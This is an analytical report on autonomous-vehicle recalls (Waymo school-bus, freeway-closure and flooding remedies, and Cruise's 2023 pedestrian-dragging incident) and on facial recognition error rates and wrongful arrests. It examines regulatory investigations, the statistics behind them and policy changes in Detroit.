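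NHTSA had one incident on file when it opened the investigation, but it reasoned that there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past the bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but did not agree to suspend operations during those hours, because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo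 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

There was already some reason to doubt the fix. Waymo had written to reassure the district on 5 November, and the district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then, according to School Bus Fleet. Those five may not all count against the fix, because installation only began on 5 November and some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

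Waymo attributed 12 citations across all the cities where it operates to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's district alone had 19 violations, so at least seven of those are not among Waymo's 12. These may not have led to citations, but some could have had a different cause, which the November fix would not have removed.

### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA's investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the agency gathers facts to decide whether there may be a defect. Its main tool is a letter that the company must answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, has 12 numbered requests. Among other things, Waymo had to provide:

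- the criteria that the car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether the car may pass a stopped school bus
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- separate counts of complaints, crash reports, lawsuits and citations over three years
- for each incident, the exact software version, the time of any request for remote help, and the causes and contributing factors
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, including video of what any remote assistant did
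- a synchronised rendering of the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements
- every relevant design change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days

A company that does not answer fully and promptly risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Investigators can use the rendering to check Waymo's explanation. If the explanation is right, the software's records should show that, just before each car drove on, the software had classed that car as an obstacle to the bus or to another priority vehicle. Any incident without such a record needs a different explanation.

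The number of bus encounters is the exposure, a figure that most incident reviewers never get.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

Driverless cars sometimes need help with a confusing scene. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the car, for example by answering a question or suggesting a path, but the car does the driving.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

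Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, another human driver passed it on the right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose arms were still extended. The driver behind followed, bringing the total to six vehicles, five of them with human drivers.

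The software did better than the people here until it acted on the assistant's answer. The fix may have worked as intended, because it stopped the cars from giving other vehicles' progress priority over waiting for a bus, and this car waited. The failure was in the safeguard for cases where the software was unsure.

The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. Treating this as human error and retraining the assistant, much as Uber retrained operators it caught using their phones before the Tempe crash, would leave several questions about the design unanswered. How clearly could someone in Michigan see the lights and the arms on a screen? How long did the assistant have to answer, and how many other cars were waiting? Should one answer have been enough to override a car that had correctly stopped?

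If an assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits a few extra seconds, but a wrong "No" can send it past a child. Waymo could reduce the danger by requiring a second person to confirm any "No", or by keeping the car still for as long as its own sensors detect an extended arm. Either rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic for no reason, but that seems acceptable near a school.

### The recall query

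A recall query is an investigation into an earlier recall. NHTSA opens one when it has reason to think that the remedy did not work or that the recall covered too few vehicles. A query can lead to a demand for a new or broader recall, but it is not a finding against the company.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier evaluation. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post describing the query's opening document, reports that "a majority" of the identified incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, and that NHTSA marked the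 total as confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

The fix could have mostly worked even if a majority of the incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year has passed since the fix. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months, or ten a month. If the fix cut the rate by three-quarters, nine months of school would still bring another 22 or 23, a majority of the total. The comparison would look much worse for Waymo if most of the later incidents happened within a few weeks of the update. NHTSA has the figures needed to check this, but the public doesn't.

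Waymo's reply has weaknesses too. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a ticket only if someone records it and an authority issues one, and the first known event in this case led to no ticket. Still, if enforcement has stayed much the same, about five months of school without a ticket is a real improvement on 12 tickets in seven weeks.

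Both accounts could be true. The later incidents may have clustered between November 2025 and March 2026, before further changes to the software or remote assistance solved the problem. NHTSA could then find that the recall remedy was inadequate even though the cars now stop properly.

The January event is a further complication because the recall report does not mention remote assistance. A car that moves because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer has the defect if the defect is defined as passing stopped school buses, but not if it is defined as the faulty priority rule. The broader definition suits a recall better, since a child crossing the road is in the same danger either way. Engineers need the narrower one, because they can't repair a behaviour without knowing which part produced it. It is still unresolved how many of the later incidents had the original cause, how many involved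 a remote assistant, and whether Waymo will have to conduct another recall.

### Cruise in October 2023

Another rule meant to keep a car out of the way contributed to a far worse outcome in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

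Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, which is reasonable after a minor bump. The software had also lost track of the woman once she was on the ground, although her legs were still visible in a camera's image. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a collision like this one.

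As in the school bus case, the rule was sensible but became dangerous when the car misread the scene. Both companies changed the rules for when the car should move. This is a good place to intervene because engineers can't eliminate every misreading, but they can make the car stay still by default when a person may be near the wheels.

Cruise's handling of the regulators did more damage to the company than the software fault did. Its first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The day after the crash, staff showed officials video of it but did not point out what happened after the car first stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended at that first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

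Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had relied on the video alone to convey what had happened, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with it. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, for which it paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

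The omission also mattered for safety. Regulators who believed the car had hit the woman and stopped would have looked at whether it could have braked sooner. They would have had no reason to ask about the pull-over rule, the part of the failure that other Cruise cars were about to repeat.

### A collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, and the company told NHTSA the same day. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes video of the collision from the car and a school camera. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving along the next street at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the street between that car and the one ahead. The Waymo car braked but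 hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation concerns whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The issue is whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly, which does not depend on any component having failed.

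Waymo argues that its car did better than a person would have. The company said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It said this difference demonstrated the car's "material safety benefit" (Education Week, 2026).

The comparison is relevant but leaves out the disputed point, because it gives both drivers the same speed at the start. A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures shows how much that speed mattered. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Between 17 and 6 mph, the fall is:

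17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car travelling at √253, or about 15.9 mph, can therefore stop in the same distance. If the Waymo car had still been going at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier on the road, and had braked equally hard at the same spot, it would have stopped just before it reached the girl. A human driver takes longer to react and would have had to be going even more slowly to stop in time. The calculation is approximate, and a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl might have been somewhere else.

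According to NHTSA's opening document, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, after examining the video, describes a queue of waiting cars. The NTSB's version makes the danger easier to foresee, because a line of cars outside a school at half past eight is a sign that doors are about to open, and a careful driver might well slow down.

Investigators could measure how fast people drive on that street during drop-off. If most drive at 20 mph, Waymo can fairly say that its car was more careful than average. Regulators might still ask for more, since a company can make every car in its fleet slow down near schools, which nobody can do with human drivers. Both agencies' investigations were still open in November 2026.

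### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its cars twice in 2026 for driving where road crews had closed a freeway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first recall, of 3,871 vehicles, which the company decided on in June. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new operating measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a lane and into active construction.

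Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one.

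It did not end the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and one that had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo stopped using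 freeways nationwide.

On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy and knew of no related collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

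The June recall and the November closed-lane recall both concern cars driving into lanes that crews had closed, but it isn't established that they concern the same defect. The three cars that passed cones in November behaved much like the seven in May. However, the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth. "Failing to recognise a closure" could also describe several separate faults. The June recall itself combined two patterns, since the Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp and the Bay Area cars drove between cones.

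If this is the same fault that the June remedy addressed, the remedy was incomplete. If it is new, Waymo defined the June defect too narrowly to prevent the harm it was worried about. Either way, the tests before the cars returned to freeways in June did not reveal the problem.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, made a similar criticism after the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He thinks such failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asks why the company did not declare these fixes as recalls from the start, and how many other fixes the public has never heard about.

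Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps" in a rigorous approach to safety. Quick fixes make sense, because a company that waited for the formal process would leave cars on the road with a known fault. Waymo also took its cars off freeways after the April and May events without being ordered to. But Koopman objects more to how Waymo checked its fixes than to how quickly it made them. Cars entered closed lanes again after the April measures, the June software and the 6 November update, and by then Waymo had good reason to doubt that its tests resembled real road closures.

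### Four kinds of remedy

These recalls used four kinds of remedy, which fail in different ways.

| Remedy | Where Waymo used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software change | School buses; construction zones; manual traffic control | Works only if engineers have found the right cause |
| Narrower operating limits | Freeway driving; bad weather | Protects people only until the company lifts the limits |
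| Map changes | Flooded roads | Covers only the places and conditions the company knows about |
| New tools or procedures for remote staff | Construction zones | Depends on someone seeing the scene correctly and in time |

A company can respond to a defect before it has repaired the software, as Waymo did in its May 2026 flooding recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that 3,791 cars could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while a permanent remedy was still in development. It defined the recalled equipment as the driving system before these changes, so a car could leave the affected group without any change in how it handled water.

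Operating limits are the most dependable short-term remedy because they work whatever caused the failure. For example, a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But the limits are expensive for the company, so it has a strong reason to lift them as soon as it believes the software is ready.

Map changes work well for hazards in fixed places, such as a road that floods in every heavy storm. They are less useful for a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, unless Waymo receives the crew's plans in time. After the Phoenix events, the company introduced operating measures to identify planned closures, but the Bay Area events showed that its cars also had to recognise cones.

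In the June recall, Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This usefully limits the harm after the software has failed. But the January school bus event showed that remote assistants can answer wrongly, so they can't be considered an independent safeguard without measuring how often they do.

### Evidence that a fix works

The quickest way to check a fix is to replay the recorded incidents through the old and new software. If the old version doesn't reproduce the failure, engineers have probably misunderstood the cause. They also have to check whether the change has caused new failures. For example, a car that always stays stopped would pass every school bus test but block an ambulance that needed it to move.

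Replays cover only the situations engineers already know about, so the company also needs evidence from the road. For school buses, the best measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the true figure was 3,000, the 12 citations over about seven weeks came from about 21,000 encounters, or one citation for every 1,750.

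By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3 × 17,500 = 52,500 encounters without a citation to show with 95% confidence that the fix had cut this rate by at least 90%. That would take 17 or 18 weeks of school. When Waymo filed the recall in December 2025, the fix had been on every car for less than four weeks. That was too short for road results to give the company good reason for confidence in the fix, although replays could have done so.

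The count has to use the same method before and after the fix. If police grow tired of ticketing driverless cars, citations will fall even if the cars behave as before. Reviewers should also separate violations by cause, so that a drop in software errors doesn't hide a rise in wrong answers from remote staff. For closed lanes, they should measure how often cars enter a closure they encounter, across several cities and different arrangements of signs and cones. A month without incidents is weak evidence that the fix worked if the cars met few closures, and no evidence if they weren't driving on freeways.

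Ideally, someone other than Waymo would count the failures. The bus in the January event had cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. A school district with such cameras could count violations without relying on Waymo, and Waymo could report how often its cars had encountered those buses. NHTSA has already asked Waymo for encounter counts for every car, and publishing even the totals before and after 17 November 2025 would let outsiders judge the fix.

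## Facial recognition: from false match to wrongful arrest

A false match by facial recognition software harms someone only when somebody acts on it, whereas a driverless car can hurt someone within seconds of misreading a scene. In the best-known American case, more than a year passed between a theft and the arrest of the wrong man. Police officers, a supposed witness and a magistrate all had a chance to catch the mistake, so a review has to cover their decisions as well as the software.

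### Matching faces and setting a threshold

Facial recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a template, a list of numbers, and calculates a similarity score for any two templates. One-to-one matching, or verification, compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person, with a gallery of known faces. The gallery may contain arrest photographs, driving licence photographs or a watchlist of people the police are seeking.

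Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between different people but more missed matches between photographs of the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over this setting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members to arrest photographs of other people. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. That was a fair criticism of the test, but a police force that kept the default would have run the same risk of false matches.

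Investigators often search with no threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes two kinds of one-to-many search. In a "lights out" search, the system reports only faces that score above the threshold, and nobody reviews the results. In an investigation, it returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. In Grother's example, the investigator gets eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would have returned one.

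### What the NIST tests measure

Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which runs the best-known tests of face matching. Companies submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that they cannot see. It usually sets the threshold to produce a chosen rate of false matches and then measures how many true matches the software misses. The Federation of American Scientists gives these results for the best systems:

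| Test | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, two high-quality frontal photographs (January 2025) | 1 in 33,000 comparisons | About 1 in 800 |
| One-to-one, two arrest photographs (March 2026) | 1 in a million comparisons | 1 in 500 |
| One-to-many, an arrest photograph against 1.6 million others (2025) | About 1 in 300 searches | About 1 in 2,000 |

Error rates in these tests have halved roughly every two years. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it using later and worse pictures of himself. In the 2026 version of this demonstration, the software ranked his portrait first when the search used a photograph of him in full profile.

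The results depend heavily on the type of image. When NIST used pictures from a self-service kiosk to search a gallery of visa photographs, instead of using arrest photographs, the best system's miss rate rose to about one in 30. A kiosk is still an easy setting, because the person stands close to the camera and wants the system to work.

### Why police searches are harder

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face matching works. Blur, shadow, low resolution, a turned head or a covered face can each put a picture outside this range. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) note in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that NIST has added webcam pictures, which make up 14% of its dataset, but these still look little like frames from a street camera.

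A blurry probe image can produce a false match that looks strong, instead of harmlessly returning no match. Grother shows that a face only 32 pixels wide can get a high similarity score against a different person, and that turning the head increases both false matches and missed matches.

Larger galleries also create more chances for a false match. In the NIST search above, one false match per 300 searches of 1.6 million faces is about one in 500 million comparisons. If the threshold stayed the same and the comparisons were independent, a gallery of 12 million would produce a false match in about one search in 45, and a gallery of 300 million in more than four searches out of ten. A company can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more true matches.

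The greatest difference is that the person in the picture may not be in the gallery. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a guide to the tests by the software company Neurotechnology, explains that NIST's miss rate for investigations covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. When the person is not in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject every candidate.

Suppose police search for 100 suspects, 60 of whom are in the gallery, and the software ranks the right person first in 95% of those 60 cases. The top candidate is then the right person in 57 searches and a stranger in the other 43, including 40 in which the suspect was not in the gallery. The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though 43% of the top candidates were innocent, and the police would not know which suspects were missing from the gallery.

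### Sixty thousand passers-by

In live facial recognition, police cameras scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. Suppose that 60,000 people walk past, of whom 10 are on the list. The system finds 89% of those 10 and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of everyone else:

- correct alerts: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- false alerts: 59,990 / 6,000 ≈ 10

About 9 alerts are right and 10 are wrong, so an officer who stops someone after an alert has slightly less than an even chance of having the right person. False alerts are this common, even with a false match rate of one in 6,000, because passers-by who are not on the watchlist outnumber those who are by 6,000 to one. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, all the alerts are false.

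Early trials in London did worse. Canmetin and colleagues cite a 2019 independent review that could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Some of the 34 unconfirmed matches may also have been correct.

Police now report much better results. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, lists 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, among more than three million faces in the previous year. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 2025 totals of more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests. If both describe the same year, the false alert rate was about one in 290,000 faces, nearly 50 times lower than in the example. At that rate, the example's 60,000 passers-by would set off 9 correct alerts and, on most days, no false ones.

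The Metropolitan Police (Met) usually sets the threshold at 0.64, above its minimum of 0.6, which may explain part of the improvement. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people, and field data can't show how many because nobody knows which of them walked past without an alert. The false alert counts also come from the Met itself.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct. The force called the technology "100 percent" accurate, but by the rule of three, zero false alerts in 180,000 faces is compatible with a false alert rate as high as one in 60,000.

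British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September, the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

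The software's false match rate at the stations was therefore at least as low as the Met's. But in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met made 173 arrests after more than 470,000 people had passed its cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At the same rate, the railway trial would have led to more than 180 arrests. It may have led to fewer because few wanted people used the stations, because the watchlist was shorter, or because the system missed them, but the published counts don't show which.

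A false alert can do harm without an arrest. In 2024 the Met's system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, and Canmetin and colleagues report that the police stop that followed was "aggressive". Still, a person stopped this way can show the officer who they are on the spot. The American arrests began with searches of recorded images, and the suspects learned of the search only after the police had decided they had the right person.

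### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. They accused him of stealing watches from a Shinola store in 2018. The error passed through five steps:

1. Police took the probe image from the store's security video. Metro Times describes two blurry photographs, and a shadow obscured the thief's face.
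2. The software flagged Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match, according to CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The licence had expired, so the picture was also out of date, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, points out.
3. In a search of this kind, an analyst has to decide whether any candidate is good enough to pass on. Detroit police say in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* that they had only general policies at the time of the arrest and introduced three separate sign-offs afterwards.
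4. Police showed a set of photographs, including one of Williams, to someone who had never seen the theft. Fitzgerald calls this person a security guard, and the Federation of American Scientists calls them an employee of the store's insurance company. Either way, this "witness" had only the video to go on, and chose Williams.
5. A detective applied for a warrant, and a magistrate granted it. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises the lawsuit that followed, which alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving things out.

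The line-up added no independent evidence, because a person was repeating the software's comparison of a shadowy face with a photograph of Williams. Nobody checked his alibi, which could have cleared him however similar the pictures looked. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### Porcha Woodruff and Christopher Gatlin

Two later cases went wrong in similar ways, even though both had a real eyewitness.

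| | Robert Williams | Porcha Woodruff | Christopher Gatlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Theft from a shop | Robbery and carjacking | Assault on a security guard |
| Who picked out the suspect | Someone who had not seen the theft | An eyewitness | The injured guard, after police steered him |
| What should have raised doubt | An alibi that police didn't check | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the video was not | A hooded, partly hidden face and no corroborating evidence |
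| Time in custody | 30 hours | 11 hours | 17 months |

Detroit police arrested Woodruff in February 2023, three years after arresting Williams. Requiring a genuine eyewitness would not have prevented her arrest, because the police had one.

Gatlin's case in St Louis had the worst outcome of the three. He needed two years to clear his name, and police later admitted that steering the guard was improper. The guard's identification was weak evidence once officers had suggested whom to pick, even if he was a good witness to the assault. The Federation of American Scientists dates Gatlin's arrest to 2020, while the ACLU's list dates it to August 2021.

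### Why a human check often fails

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, which weakens the usual police defence of facial recognition, that a person reviews every match. In a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues, which Fitzgerald cites, 150 novices were wrong 19% of the time. Professional reviewers who made more than 50 comparisons a day were wrong 10% of the time, but those who made ten or fewer were wrong 24% of the time. Practice may explain the difference, or people who are bad at the task may not stay in busy units.

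The Federation of American Scientists reports that algorithms make most of their errors on pairs of faces that people also find hard, and that adding a person's judgement can lower accuracy. People are also worse at recognising faces of other races than faces of their own.

Eyewitnesses are also less able to expose a false match when it comes from a face search. The search looks through perhaps millions of people for those who most resemble the culprit, so any innocent person it picks will be a look-alike. Fitzgerald contrasts this with fingerprints. Investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombing through a fingerprint, but there was no reason for his face to resemble the real bomber's, so a witness could have helped to clear him.

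Suppose a line-up shows six innocent people, one of them the suspect, and the witness picks someone half the time, about the rate of mistaken identification in the laboratory studies that Fitzgerald cites. If all six look equally like the culprit, the witness picks the suspect in one line-up out of 12, or 8%. If a face search chose the suspect, and the suspect's likeness to the culprit attracts four out of every five picks, the figure rises to 40%. The identification is then much weaker evidence, even though the witness is no more careless. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after line-ups of this kind.

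A reviewer may not know that a facial recognition search took place. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, which made an unexplained software result look like a human identification. Williams spent six months in jail over crimes in a state she had never visited.

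Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, makes all of this worse. *The Washington Post* asked police departments for records of arrests that followed a face search, and Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarises the findings. Forty departments shared records, 23 of them in enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Those departments may not be typical, but fifteen is too many for the practice to be a rare lapse.

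### Who gets falsely matched

In NIST's tests, false match rates differ greatly between demographic groups, while miss rates differ fairly little. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. In the most extreme case, the top system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, against once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

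These ratios come from good photographs at a single threshold, and the most extreme one is partly noise because it divides one uncertain estimate by another. Cameras and labelling errors also differ between countries. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists' researchers that the racial difference in practice is more like a factor of 1.5. He has an interest in a low number, and there is no large collection of street camera images that outsiders could use to check it. Grother's slides show that the differences aren't limited to old people or women. For men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm's false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born.

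In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, tested the Met's system in live settings. The Met says the NPL found it "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses. This is only partly reassuring, because a threshold that produces very few false alerts also leaves very few to compare between groups. Canmetin and colleagues add that the test included too few 12- to 18-year-olds and no younger children. This matters because police watchlists have included children as young as 12, according to Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*.

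In the Met's own data, eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, which most statisticians would not call significant. If three in ten were, chance would do so only about one time in 600. The Met may have used a different comparison, such as the make-up of its watchlist, since a watchlist with more Black faces produces more false matches for Black passers-by. That would mean the algorithm was not at fault, but it would not excuse the deployment, because officers would still have stopped the same people.

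Relative differences in error rates matter less when errors are very rare. Twelve false alerts in a year is a small number, however unevenly they fall. But an American detective who searches a huge gallery with a blurry picture can't rely on errors being rare, because an investigative search always returns somebody.

### Nine wrongful arrests or fourteen

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler counted fourteen. All fourteen arrests happened by August 2025, so new arrests between the two counts don't explain the difference.

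The lower figure may rest on an older list, since *The Washington Post* already knew of eight cases in January 2025. The ACLU also looks for such cases, represents some of the people involved and includes arrests in which the police's role in the search is unclear. Kimberlee Williams is on its list although nobody has established who ran the search, so a count restricted to police searches might leave her out. Both sources say "at least", so they don't strictly contradict each other.

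Both tallies are probably too low. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case wasn't added to the list until almost five years later. People can discover a false match only if someone tells them about the facial recognition search, and 17 of the 40 departments that shared records with the *Post* could not show whether their officers had corroborated the match. Neither tally includes an exposure figure, such as the number of searches, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

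Wrongful arrests have continued even as the software has improved. The ACLU's list includes between one and three in every year from 2019 to 2025, with the most in 2025. Over much of that period, the error rate in NIST's arrest-photograph searches fell by a factor of five. Police may have been searching more often, which would hide some of the benefit, but most of these arrests also involved mistakes that a better algorithm would not correct.

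### What changed in Detroit

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) keeps the agreement enforceable for four years. Its rules cover each step that failed:

- Examiners must reject a probe image of unsuitable quality, and a second examiner and a supervisor have to approve any lead.
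- The report on a lead must describe the flaws in the probe image, give the date of the matching photograph, and warn that any result is false if the suspect isn't in the database.
- Police may hold a photo line-up only if they already have independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and only with someone who saw the culprit in person.
- The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
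- A lead and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest. Officers need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.

The department also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face search from February 2017 to August 2023 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

Police may run facial recognition searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so today a watch theft would not qualify, but the carjacking in Woodruff's case would. The line-up rule might have protected her, because officers would have needed a reason to suspect her other than the facial recognition match before they showed her picture to anyone.

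Detroit police have since almost stopped running facial recognition searches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. One of the nine produced a lead. Woodruff's lawsuit probably contributed to the decline, which began before the settlement.

The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest since Woodruff's, but it is too early to credit the rules for this. If the city ran roughly 500 searches from 2019 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests amount to one for every 170 or so. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.2 wrongful arrests even under the old rules. The rules have reduced the chances for error, but nobody can yet say whether each search is safer. Examiners may even have got worse at the task, because handling nine searches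 a year gives them very little practice.

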